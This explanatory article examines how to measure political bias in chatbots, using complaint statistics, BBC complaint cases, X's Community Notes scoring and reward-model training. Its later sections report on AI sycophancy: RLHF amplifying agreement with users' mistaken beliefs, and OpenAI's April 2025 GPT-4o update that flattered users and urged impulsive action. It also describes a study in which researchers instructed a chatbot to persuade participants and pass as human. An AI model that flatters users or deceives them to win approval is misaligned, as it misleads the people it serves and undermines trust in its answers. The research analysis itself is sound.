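The participants also had a good reason for caution that the warnings didn't mention. The researchers had told the chatbot to persuade participants and to try to pass as human, although participants knew they were talking to ChatGPT. The researchers disclosed these instructions only at the end, when they also told participants that research on the direction of AI bias was inconclusive.

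Arguing back can also be sensible. A user who asks for evidence on rent control may end up better informed than one who agrees at once, but the argumentativeness scores do not separate good objections from bad ones. The economists' six positions are not all beyond dispute either. For example, whether buying American goods makes the country wealthier may depend on what counts as wealth, so a user who kept their original belief was not necessarily reasoning badly.

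People can also trust a chatbot too much. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* describes experiments in which researchers gave chatbots a partisan slant. Republicans who talked to a liberal chatbot moved money in a budgeting task towards education and welfare and away from public safety. About half the people who used a slanted chatbot noticed the bias, but it still influenced them. An accurate warning beforehand might have protected them better, whereas DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings made people resist a chatbot instructed to be truthful.

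## What complaints reveal, and how Community Notes corrects for raters' politics

A warning can lead people to call ChatGPT biased even though its answers have not changed, so an accusation of bias does not prove that the model is slanted. It may still be evidence, and its strength depends on how much more often people complain about a slanted model than about a fair one.

A single complaint is weak evidence that a model is biased. Suppose partisans send 5 complaints per 1,000 users about a neutral model and 8 per 1,000 about one that leans against them. If a developer thinks its model is equally likely to be neutral or to lean against Republicans, a complaint from a Republican raises the chance that it leans against them from 50 percent to 8 / (8 + 5), or about 62 percent.

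More complaints help only if the developer knows how often users complain about a neutral model and how often they complain about a slanted one. Among 10,000 Republican users, the neutral model would attract about 50 complaints and the slanted one about 80, which are easy to tell apart. But nobody has a model that everyone accepts as neutral, so nobody can measure the rate for a neutral model. If Republicans have heard so often that chatbots are "woke" that they send 8 complaints per 1,000 users about a neutral model too, 80 complaints are no evidence of slant.

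Raw totals also depend on who uses the product. Say a neutral model has a million users, 700,000 of them Democrats and 300,000 Republicans, and both groups complain at 5 per 1,000. The company gets 3,500 complaints that the model leans right and 1,500 that it leans left, and may wrongly conclude that it leans right. It might draw the same conclusion about a model that leans left. If Republicans complained at 8 per 1,000, they would send 2,400 complaints, and Democrats would still send more unless their rate fell below about 3.4 per 1,000. Dividing each side's total by its number of users removes this error, but a company that doesn't ask users for their party can't easily do it.

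### Who complains

Even correct rates describe only the people who write in. Vallone and colleagues warned in 1985 that partisans who are satisfied with coverage, or pleased by a bias in their favour, seldom say so. They added that some protesters may see no bias and may only be pressing for better treatment.

A small group can therefore make most of the complaints. If 2 percent of Republicans are activists who complain at a rate of 150 per 1,000, and the rest complain at 2 per 1,000, the overall rate is still about 5 per 1,000, but the activists make 60 percent of the complaints. In the news experiments, people this committed were the most likely to see hostility in balanced text.

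Figures from the BBC (2019) show how uneven complaints can be. In the two weeks from 25 November 2019, shortly before a British general election, two programmes drew about three quarters of the 25,686 complaints it received about programmes. Nearly half of the total (12,172) alleged that one edition of *The Andrew Marr Show* was biased against the prime minister, Boris Johnson. Another 6,934 accused a documentary about meat of bias against British farming, and the BBC noted that these arrived "after invitations to complain were posted online". The BBC cautions that the number of complaints received is "not an indication of how serious an issue ...".

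People who are unhappy with the BBC's first reply can take a complaint to its Executive Complaints Unit. In 11 findings from about the same fortnight, the unit rejected every complaint, including several about political bias. This is weak evidence that the complainers were wrong, because the BBC was judging itself. But it does show that the unit's investigators don't consider a complaint justified just because someone persists with it or many people make it.

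### When both sides complain

After the election, Tony Hall, the BBC's director-general, defended its coverage by pointing out that criticism had come from all sides. His own head of news, Fran Unsworth, had said earlier that month that she didn't necessarily accept this argument (The Guardian, *BBC chief dismisses accusations of bias in politics coverage*, 2019).

Unsworth had good reason for doubt, since both sides can complain about a text that clearly leans one way. The number of complaints from each side might be more revealing. If a chatbot has a million users from each party, each side might send 5,000 complaints when it is neutral, but Republicans might send 8,000 and Democrats 3,000 when it leans left. People who cite complaints from both sides as evidence of balance rarely give such figures. The BBC's (2020) election-night complaints log has a single entry for 243 complaints alleging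 bias "both for and against Labour and the Conservatives", so the split could have been 122 to 121 or 240 to 3.

An earlier BBC case shows a limit of this argument. In 2005 the BBC's governors responded to many complaints about its reporting of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict by appointing an independent panel, which had a content analysis of the coverage to work from. The panel found no deliberate or systematic bias, but The Independent reported that it judged the coverage inconsistent, incomplete and misleading. One fault, according to the Mail & Guardian's *BBC’s slammed for ‘misleading’ coverage* (2006), was that the BBC did not adequately report the hardships of Palestinians living under occupation.

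Yet campaigners who thought the BBC was biased against Israel also welcomed the findings. Conger's *Jewish leaders praise report on BBC* quotes the founder of one such group, BBCWatch, who was pleased that the BBC had recognised problems with its coverage. So the same reporting could both anger Israel's supporters and leave out something important about the Palestinians. An editor who dismissed the complaints because they came from both sides would never have looked for the omission.

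A lack of complaints would have been no better a guide. Press Gazette reported that viewers and listeners generally thought the coverage was unbiased, but that many admitted they did not understand the conflict. People can't easily notice when a report omits something they have never heard of.

The midpoint between two sets of critics also isn't necessarily fair. In *How truth gets lost in the BBC’s search for balance*, a collection of readers' letters responding to Hall, one reader points out that if one side lies and the other doesn't, a broadcaster attacked by both is somewhere between truth and lies. An article from the University of East Anglia objects instead that some critics attack broadcasters in bad faith. It recommends taking criticism seriously but with some skepticism, which is sensible but doesn't help an editor decide which criticisms to believe.

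### Comparing two versions of a chatbot

A developer can learn more from a change in complaints than from their level. If the same reader judges two versions of a chatbot, and the reader's misreading (d), neutral point (n) and beliefs about the source (c) stay the same, these terms of the illustrative formula cancel. The change in perceived slant then equals the change in the answers' own slant:

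p₂ − p₁ = s₂ − s₁

The developer still doesn't know whether either version is neutral, but can tell which way the answers have moved.

The safest way to do this is to assign users to the two versions at random, over the same period and without telling them which they have. Comparing this month's complaints with last month's could be misleading if a politician attacked the company in between, and announcing that the new version is "less biased" could change c. Misreadings might also change if one version writes much longer answers.

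The direction of the change in each party's complaints matters more than the total.

| Republicans' complaints | Democrats' complaints | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | Rise | Answers moved to the right |
| Rise | Fall | Answers moved to the left |
| Fall | Fall | Answers are better, or are closer to each user's own views |
| Rise | Rise | Answers are worse in some other way, or balance now annoys both sides |

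To tell apart the two explanations in the third row, a developer can give the same answers to users from both parties.

Complaints are also rare, so these tests need many people. If a new version cuts Republicans' complaints from 8 to 6 per 1,000, a test with 10,000 Republicans on each version would find a difference of only about 1.7 standard errors, which could well be chance. With 100,000 on each, it would be more than five standard errors.

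### Repeating the request with the politics reversed

Some complaints are specific enough to check individually. If a user says that a chatbot gave the wrong date for a vote in Congress, someone can look up the date, whatever the user's politics. If a user says that the chatbot refused to write a joke about a Democratic senator but would have written one about a Republican, someone can make both requests.

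The students who watched the news from Beirut made this second kind of accusation when they complained of double standards towards Israel. Nobody could test their complaint by rerunning the broadcasts with the countries swapped, but a developer can run almost the same test on a chatbot by swapping the countries in a prompt.

A chatbot's answers vary, so one attempt at each request is not enough. Suppose the developer makes each request 20 times, and the chatbot refuses the joke about the Democrat 14 times and the one about the Republican 3 times. If it treated the two requests alike, a difference that large would occur only about once in a thousand such tests. The complaint is then justified, even if the user is a fierce partisan who complains often. If the chatbot refuses both requests about equally often, the user probably got an ordinary refusal and assumed that the other side would have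 been treated better.

The test has to keep everything else the same. Since chatbots respond to loaded words and to a user's stated party, the developer should reverse those too. A conservative's question about "illegal immigrants" needs a counterpart from a user on the left who uses equally loaded language and has revealed just as much about their politics. Stored memories of the complainer's earlier chats may also matter.

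Reversal also requires a true mirror image, which some requests don't have. Two senators from different parties may differ in other ways too, for instance if one has been convicted of a crime. A chatbot that helps someone argue that the 2020 election was fair, but adds a warning when asked to argue that it was stolen, treats the two requests differently because the evidence is different. For such requests, the test can detect the difference in treatment but can't show whether it is justified. It also doesn't help with the most common kind of complaint, that an answer simply "leans left".

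### How Community Notes scores a note

The social network X has spent years on a version of this harder problem. Its Community Notes programme, which began in 2021 as Birdwatch when X was called Twitter, lets volunteers write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Since partisans tend to reject notes that correct their own side, a simple average would favour the side with more raters.

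Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the solution, a model that predicts each rating as

rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The rater intercept measures how favorably a person rates notes in general. The two factors, one for the rater and one for the note, represent viewpoint. The model predicts a higher rating when they have the same sign and a lower one when their signs differ. The note intercept is the helpfulness that remains after the model accounts for these effects, and X uses it to decide whether to publish the note. The model estimates the factors from patterns of agreement between raters across many notes, without data on anyone's party.

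In a small example, the overall mean is 0.25 and every rater intercept is zero. Left-wing raters have a factor of −1 and right-wing raters have a factor of +1. Ten people rate each of two notes.

| Note | Left-wing raters | Right-wing raters | Plain average | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, all rating 1 | 5, all rating 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| B | 9, all rating 1 | 1, rating 0 | 0.90 | −0.50 | 0.25 |

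For note A, the model predicts ratings of 0.25 + 0 + 0.50 + (−1 × −0.25) = 1 from the left and 0.25 + 0 + 0.50 + (1 × −0.25) = 0.5 from the right, which match the actual ratings exactly. The same calculation for note B gives 1 and 0. Note B has the higher average only because nine of its ten raters were on the side that liked it. With the raters' politics removed, note A scores 0.50 and note B scores 0.25. The threshold for publication is 0.40, so only note A passes.

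X's real calculation is stricter. It chooses the numbers that minimise the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large values, and the penalty on intercepts (0.15) is five times that on factors (0.03). The model therefore attributes as much of the ratings as it can to viewpoint before attributing any to a note's helpfulness. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) calculates that the penalty has the same effect as giving every note about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. With ten real ratings, note A's score would drop from 0.50 to about 0.26, and the note would need 36 similar ratings to reach 0.40. X also requires a note's factor to be between −0.5 and 0.5, among other conditions.

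In surveys of Twitter users, the method chose notes that people found more helpful than those chosen by simpler methods, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans. Still, nearly 80 percent of Democrats found the chosen notes helpful, compared with about half of Republicans. In a separate experiment, people were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or share a post if they saw a note on it. Wojcik and colleagues worked for Twitter, but X publishes the system's code and data, so outsiders have been able to examine it since.

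### Few notes, late notes and vanishing notes

Their main finding is that most notes never appear. Of 857,256 notes that people and AI programs wrote between November 2025 and August 2026, X published 91,670, or about 11 percent. Laprevotte also reports that published notes appear on average 26 hours after the post, by which time most of the people who will see the post have already seen it. Meta, according to Laprevotte, publishes only 6 percent of the notes in its own version of Community Notes.

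Many unpublished notes are probably not bad. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that scored too low but met the main model's other conditions, and found that a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Waiting often doesn't help, because 44 percent of the older notes in this group received no more ratings that counted after their first day. Even a favourable vote can work against a note if it comes from someone who calls nearly everything helpful, because it may add less to the note's total than to the total required.

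*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) examined notes up to July 2024 and found that 30 percent of those displayed later disappeared. Once a note was displayed, it received many ratings. People whose past ratings resembled the note author's became more supportive, while people whose ratings had differed became more negative. Notes about politics or health were more likely to disappear.

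This looks like the finding about genetically modified food, where partisans saw more hostility in a text when they thought many people would read it. A rater who tolerates an obscure note may object when X displays it to everyone. But publication also shows the note to new people, including supporters of the person it corrects, and some may vote it down tactically. Chuai and colleagues' data can't separate these explanations.

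Sabotaging Community Notes may be quite easy. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's code on simulated ratings, so they knew which notes were truly helpful. The system missed only about 1 percent of the helpful notes when every rater judged every note, but it missed more than 40 percent under every set of assumptions when ratings were as sparse as X's really are. X tries to exclude raters who often disagree with the eventual verdict, but once about 12 percent of raters consistently voted down helpful notes, they shifted the verdicts themselves, so the safeguard failed and the system published no helpful notes.

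The simulations may understate the quality of published notes. In some of them, almost 80 percent of published notes were unhelpful. But in a study that Laprevotte cites, medical professionals checked real notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged 98 percent of them accurate. Vaccine notes can cite medical research, though, so notes about politics may be less accurate.

Making notes easier to publish can also make it easier for coordinated accounts to push through notes they choose. Laprevotte proposes that X also publish any note whose ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes it has already published. On past data, this added 35,945 notes, which a random sample of users found about as helpful as the notes that only X's method published. In simulated attacks, a single established account could suppress 6 percent of its targets under the proposal, compared with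 24 percent under X's method. But five accounts working together could get 18 percent of their chosen notes published, compared with 4 percent under X's method.

Elections are a hard test for Community Notes because the two sides may not share enough beliefs to agree on a correction. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, examined false claims before the November midterms and found that the system had failed to flag 93.1 percent of them. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, describes the claim that elections are rigged as an article of faith in Trump's movement. A note that contradicts this claim needs approval from some of the people who believe it, so an accurate note may never appear.

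Using AI to write notes faster won't solve this, because people still have to rate the notes, and there were already too few ratings. DiResta says six AI note writers run by X itself now dominate the programme, and according to a headline from Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*, eight bots write half of X's notes.

### Applying the method to chatbot complaints

To use this method, a developer would treat each chatbot answer as a note and each user who rates it as a rater. The first obstacle is that a chatbot usually writes an answer for one person, whereas many people rate the same note. With one rating per answer, the developer can't use the model to tell whether the answer was bad or the reader was hostile. The developer would have to remove private details from answers that attracted complaints and show those answers to many other users.

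X already checks its results by showing some notes to users at random and labelling those ratings separately. It does this because people who come across a note in the ordinary way have usually seen the post in their own feed and may already have an opinion about it. Random selection would help a chatbot company even more, because it would bring in satisfied users who never complain and stop an organised campaign from choosing which answers to judge.

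The ratings would then help distinguish political slant from other faults. If a Republican complains about an answer on the minimum wage and people on both sides mark it down, the answer will have a low intercept and is probably poor in some way unrelated to party. If only people on the right mark it down, it will have a large negative factor, which is a better sign of slant than the original complaint. If hardly anyone else objects, the complaint may reflect the person's own views more than a fault in the answer.

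However, the method still has the problem of the neutral point, because its results depend on where zero is on the scale of viewpoints. Suppose we move zero to the left, so that left-wing raters are at −0.5 and right-wing raters at +1.5. The model still reproduces the ratings of note B perfectly, with the same factor of −0.50, but the note's intercept rises from 0.25 to 0.50. B now passes the 0.40 threshold even though no rating has changed, and only the separate limit on the factor keeps it from being published. The penalty on rater factors tends to pull zero towards the average rater, so if 70 percent of a chatbot's raters are Democrats, the "neutral" point may drift to the left, leaving the correction for the raters' politics incomplete. Recruiting equal numbers from each side would reduce this problem.

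A single scale may also be too simple. X's software still places everyone on one scale, which according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026) is meant to avoid reading patterns into too little data. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, an opinion from the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, warns that one scale can misrepresent societies divided by religion, language or caste as well as politics. A majority on both sides might then approve a note that harms a minority. Even in the United States, opinions about the war in Gaza don't always follow party lines. Chatbot users may disagree more about the length of answers than about the politics in them, so the main pattern in their ratings might have nothing to do with left and right.

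Stray and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties in PARETO by asking people which side they took on each issue instead of inferring it from past ratings. That works well in a paid survey, but if a company asked millions of users for their views on abortion before accepting a complaint, some would probably object.

### AI judges in place of readers

A developer may prefer to save the cost of recruiting readers by having an AI judge the answers. This makes sense for reversed requests, because an AI can quickly count refusals in thousands of pairs and a person can check a sample. But AI models have done badly at predicting whether readers will think an answer is biased.

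The two experiments in *Can AI Debias the News?* compared real readers with simulated ones. In the first, a model replaced emotive words in MSNBC opinion headlines with milder ones, and 179 Republicans rated the originals and the new versions. The change made no difference to their ratings, but six OpenAI models simulating similar conservatives all rated the new versions clearly better. In the second experiment, which changed how the headlines framed the issue, real conservatives responded. Three of the models wrongly predicted that liberals would dislike the new versions, and all six wrongly predicted that the strongest partisans would respond most.

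A company that trusted the first simulation would have softened its chatbot's vocabulary, concluded that the change had worked and kept receiving the same complaints. Real readers did not behave as the models predicted. The predictions seem to have reflected a plausible theory that loaded words cause offence, especially among committed partisans.

*How LLMs Influence Perceived Bias in Journalism* (Kaeberlein and Alikhani, 2025) also found that an AI tool for rating bias could not reproduce people's ratings of news articles. The tool gave the same score to an article that dismissed sexism and racism as fictional and to one that explained why sexism and racism were wrong, perhaps because it scored the wording rather than the argument. The study was very small, with six raters and 11 articles, and six other people might have rated the articles differently.

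These models are all old, and newer ones may predict readers better. A developer can check by asking Democrats and Republicans to rate a random sample of the answers the AI has judged. The developer should compare the AI's predictions with each party's ratings separately, because an AI that overestimates Republicans' objections and underestimates Democrats' could look accurate on average.

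## Training on user feedback, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers use ratings to change a chatbot's answers as well as to judge them, so a bias in the ratings can become a bias in the answers. Preference training usually starts with raters reading two answers to the same question and picking the better one. Developers commonly turn these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, which DiGiuseppe and Robison also used to score how much people argued with ChatGPT. Each answer gets a score called its reward, r, and the gap between two rewards determines how often raters are expected to pick one answer over the other. If 62 percent of raters pick answer A over answer B, A's reward must be about 0.5 higher. The developer then trains a reward model, usually built from a language model, to produce the rewards that best fit the raters' choices.

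The last step is optimisation. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of this step. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the best-known form of preference training.) The new probability of an answer is proportional to

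old probability × e^(β × r)

where β is the strength of the optimisation.

Strong optimisation can turn a modest preference among raters into a chatbot's usual behaviour. Suppose a chatbot initially gives a balanced answer about gun control 60 percent of the time and agrees with the user the other 40 percent. If 62 percent of raters prefer the agreeing answer, its reward is 0.5 higher. The chatbot then gives that answer 52 percent of the time with β = 1, and 83 percent of the time with the stronger optimisation of β = 4.

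### One reward for raters who disagree

A reward model normally receives the question and the answer but not the rater's politics. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context". In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from wealthy families and prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, even when it answers the few students who need it.

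A reward model that learns from scores and predicts the average score loses political disagreement in the same way, because each side's opinion counts in proportion to its share of the raters. The approval figures from PARETO, in which people on both sides of 20 issues rated chatbot answers, illustrate the possible effect.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Pool 50% liberal | Pool 80% liberal |
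|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.685 | 0.688 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.660 | 0.696 |
| Liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.610 | 0.694 |
| Conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.610 | 0.532 |

If L is the liberal share of the raters, the balanced answer averages 0.68 + 0.01L and the liberal argument averages 0.47 + 0.28L. The balanced answer therefore scores higher than the liberal argument until about 78 percent of raters are liberal, and higher than GPT's default answer until about 73 percent are. It scores lower than the conservative argument if fewer than about 22 percent are liberal. These thresholds are rough because the published averages have only two decimal places. Rounding alone could put the 73 percent figure between about 64 and 82 percent.

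A pooled reward can thus favour balance even when the raters lean clearly to one side. Personalised rewards remove this protection, because the other side's disapproval no longer counts when each user's own ratings steer that user's answers. Both groups approve of their own side's argument more than the balanced answer (0.74 against 0.68 for conservatives, 0.75 against 0.69 for liberals), so personalised rewards would favour the one-sided answer for each.

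A company might welcome this result, because Stray and colleagues report that people in PARETO who approved of an answer also tended to say they would use the AI again. The incentive may be weaker if the company asks users how fair an answer is, since people rated balanced answers almost as fair as arguments for their own side.

These calculations use mean approval scores from people who rated one answer per issue, not paired choices, which show which answer a rater prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when raters differ and data is plentiful, a Bradley–Terry reward ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of votes it wins against the others.

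Suppose 60 percent of raters are liberal, and everyone ranks a liberal argument, a balanced answer and a conservative argument in the order of their side's average approval. The liberal argument wins 60 percent of its comparisons with each of the other two, so its Borda count (its average win rate) is 0.60. The balanced answer wins 40 percent against the liberal argument and 60 percent against the conservative one, for a count of 0.50. The conservative argument's count is 0.40. The liberal argument therefore receives the highest reward, although its average approval is 0.64, compared with 0.69 for the balanced answer.

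In this extreme case, the liberal argument wins with a bare liberal majority, because a liberal's mild preference for it counts as much as a conservative's strong objection. But real raters who see little difference between two answers will split their choices, so the true threshold probably lies between 50 and 78 percent.

Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the conservatives in this example pretend to like the balanced answer best, its count rises to 0.70 and it beats the liberal argument. The liberals could respond by ranking the balanced answer last, which would return their own argument to first place. An organised group that understood the system could do the same with real feedback.

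### When raters reward agreement

A chatbot can also learn to agree with whoever is asking. Shapira and colleagues show that training with weak optimisation makes a chatbot more sycophantic if answers that agree with the user's mistaken belief get a higher average reward than answers that correct it. They added a user's wrong belief to factual questions and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions.

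They then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. On the questions where the reward favoured agreement, choosing from more answers made the chatbot more sycophantic. On the others, it made the chatbot more likely to correct the user. Optimisation strengthens whatever the reward favours, which in this test was usually correction.

The questions had right answers, unlike many questions about gun control. But the mechanism can work even if the raters have no political lean. If they reward agreement with whatever view a question expresses, the chatbot can learn to agree with both supporters and opponents of gun control.

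Shapira and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the problem is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. A hired rater may not share the view behind someone else's question about immigration, but the user who typed it usually does. The conjecture would apply directly to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, where people mostly rate answers to their own questions.

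### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, 27 April, the company had decided this behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

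The incident concerned flattery in general, not politics. OpenAI's explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives no evidence that the update made political answers more slanted or that either party complained more. The explanation is relevant here because it describes what can happen when a company trains a model on its users' approval.

To update a model, OpenAI first trains it on examples of ideal answers, then has it write its own answers and scores them with several reward signals. These include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written principles, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the chatbot behaves.

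The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI notes this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users can favour agreeable answers, and the company believes the update's changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. If the thumbs signal has 20 percent of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.8 weighted points to 0.3. If the thumbs signal has more than 40 percent, the flattering answer wins, even though the scores from each signal are the same.

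We can't be sure that the thumbs data caused the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not estimate the effect of each change separately.

### What the tests missed

Before launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive reactions, and later said this was "the wrong call".

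The A/B test used thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which are evidence much like the new reward signal. If users like flattery, it will raise both the training reward and the test results. Political flattery would be just as hard to notice, since complaints from both parties can fall when a chatbot moves closer to each user's views.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers, announce even subtle updates, and consider trials with volunteers before release.

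In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. The company did not promise to stop using feedback from users. Weighting long-term satisfaction may work against flattery if people tire of it, but it is less obvious that partisans would tire of good arguments for their own side.

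In the same statement, OpenAI promised more personalisation so that users could better control ChatGPT's behaviour. A choice of tone need not affect political answers, but if users' approval also shapes the content, it could produce the one-sided answers in the PARETO calculation. OpenAI later said that memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase. This is consistent with the Princeton audit, which found that memory had a small average effect on political slant.

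Newer models still adapt to their users. Törnberg and Schimmel found this for political answers, though the models may partly have been role-playing. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Gaebler, Isley and colleagues used a test that leaves less room for that explanation. They asked models to rate a text, such as a poem or an argument, after the user said whether they liked it. The existing models they tested for comparison gave higher ratings on average when the user liked the text.

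### Slant from the raters and from elsewhere

Raters' politics can affect a trained model, although the evidence concerns tone more than political lean. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to questions about gender. Conservatives rated the same answers as more emotionally aware than liberals did. The researchers then trained separate versions of seven models on each group's ratings. The versions trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings.

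That is larger than it sounds, because training for emotional awareness raised the score by only 0.083 in another of their experiments. But an AI model did the scoring, and its standard for emotional awareness may be closer to the liberals', which could explain part of the result.

A developer can't remove every slant by choosing different raters, because a reward model also inherits values from the language model it is built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. Among one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever, a Llama-based model scored versions of "Freedom" highest and a Gemma-based one scored versions of "Love" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

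Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models on identical data, and the difference between Llama and Gemma persisted. Two companies could therefore hire the same raters and still reward different values. The finding does not reveal a party bias, because freedom and love do not correspond neatly to right and left.

The texts in the training data may lean politically too. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports that 1.88 percent of the documents in one preference-training dataset leaned left and 0.42 percent leaned right. Left-leaning documents were more than four times as common as right-leaning ones, but nearly 98 percent of all the documents had no lean. A count of documents also doesn't show which answers the raters preferred.

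Reward models can even fail to match the preferences they are trained on. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured how strongly features such as wordiness predicted which answer was preferred. The correlation was +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people, so the models rewarded features that people slightly disliked. Retraining on examples designed to correct this helped modestly.

Reward models may not share the left lean of most chatbots. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared the scores that seven older open reward models gave to survey answers with the opinions of American demographic groups. The models matched people from the South with less formal education best, and they matched groups with more extreme ideologies poorly. Prompting the models to reflect a particular group's opinions did not solve the problem.

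The measure may explain part of this. If a reward model scores the possible answers almost equally, the measure will place it closest to groups whose members disagree with each other and furthest from committed partisans, who mostly give the same answer. Elle's results are therefore weak evidence that the models reward Southern opinions, but they do show that a chatbot's lean is a poor guide to the lean of reward models in general.

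### Balancing the raters

The simplest remedy is to recruit equal numbers of raters from each side. In the PARETO calculation, this puts the balanced answer first if raters give scores, but it may not help if they choose between pairs of answers. If half the raters are liberal and everyone follows their side's ranking, the balanced answer and the two one-sided arguments tie, each with a Borda count of 0.50. A developer who wants to reward balance therefore needs to record how strongly raters prefer an answer, as well as which one they prefer.

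Recruiting a politically balanced group of raters also costs money. Stray and colleagues had to raise their payment by a third to recruit enough conservatives. A company that relies on ratings from its own users can instead give more weight to the smaller political group, if it knows which users belong to it. If 70 percent of the raters are liberal and the company weights their ratings to count for half the total, the average is about as precise as an unweighted average from 16 percent fewer people.

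The developer also has to decide what to do when raters disagree. Ali and colleagues compared several methods of training models to be less toxic. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, averaging the ratings of each answer reduced it by 0.229, and using the majority rating reduced it by 0.158. Keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed reduced it by 0.039. Raters disagreed about roughly 85 percent of the answers, so this last method left little training data. Averaging and majority voting both leave one rating per answer, so the amount of data alone probably doesn't explain the difference between them.

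### Rewarding approval from both sides

A developer could also score each answer by its approval among the side that likes it less. The balanced answer in PARETO would score 0.68, GPT's default answer 0.60, the conservative argument 0.48 and the liberal argument 0.47. Unlike a pooled average, this ranking does not depend on which side has more raters. Community Notes uses a related idea to find notes that people with different viewpoints consider helpful.

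Stray and colleagues tested this rule for comparing finished answers, not as a reward for training. The rule requires enough ratings from each side to estimate two scores instead of one, and it gives each side nearly a veto. As with equal approval, one side's distrust of chatbots can change the result. If conservatives marked every answer 0.2 lower, the balanced answer would score 0.48 and tie with the conservative argument.

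Users may not like the results either. On issues such as abortion, where balanced answers lower approval the most, a company might lose customers to a competitor whose chatbot agrees with them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that does not require knowing anyone's politics. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, and the range is wide when raters disagree for reasons missing from the model's data. The developer can then base the reward on the low end of the range. The liberal argument would then earn less reward because many people dislike it, even if its average score were high.

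They tested this on a different conflict, between raters who judged helpfulness and raters who judged harmlessness, using prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer on 25 percent of these prompts, and the cautious version on 13 percent. The cautious version's accuracy in judging helpfulness was only slightly lower, at 66 percent compared with 68. It is unknown whether the method would work as well for politics, and it might reward bland answers that nobody dislikes.

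### Written principles and penalties for agreement

Developers can rely less on raters' general approval by writing down what a good answer should do, but this does not guarantee that a model will avoid sycophancy. OpenAI's written principles already discouraged it when the company released the April update.

Gaebler and colleagues tried to make such principles more precise. They turned Anthropic's constitution for its chatbot, Claude, into 329 criteria, such as whether an answer overstates its certainty. AI judges scored answers on the 89 criteria most relevant to the experiments, and the reward was a weighted sum of those scores. The starting weights came from AI models that ranked answers using the constitution as a guide.

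The weights based on Gemma's rankings rewarded sycophancy, although the constitution discourages it. Those based on another model, Qwen, were nearly neutral, and those based on OpenAI's GPT-OSS penalised it. AI feedback can therefore reward sycophancy, as human feedback can. But because sycophancy had its own weight, the researchers could see the mistake and correct it. A stronger penalty greatly reduced the effect of the user's stated opinion on all three models' ratings, though some effect remained.

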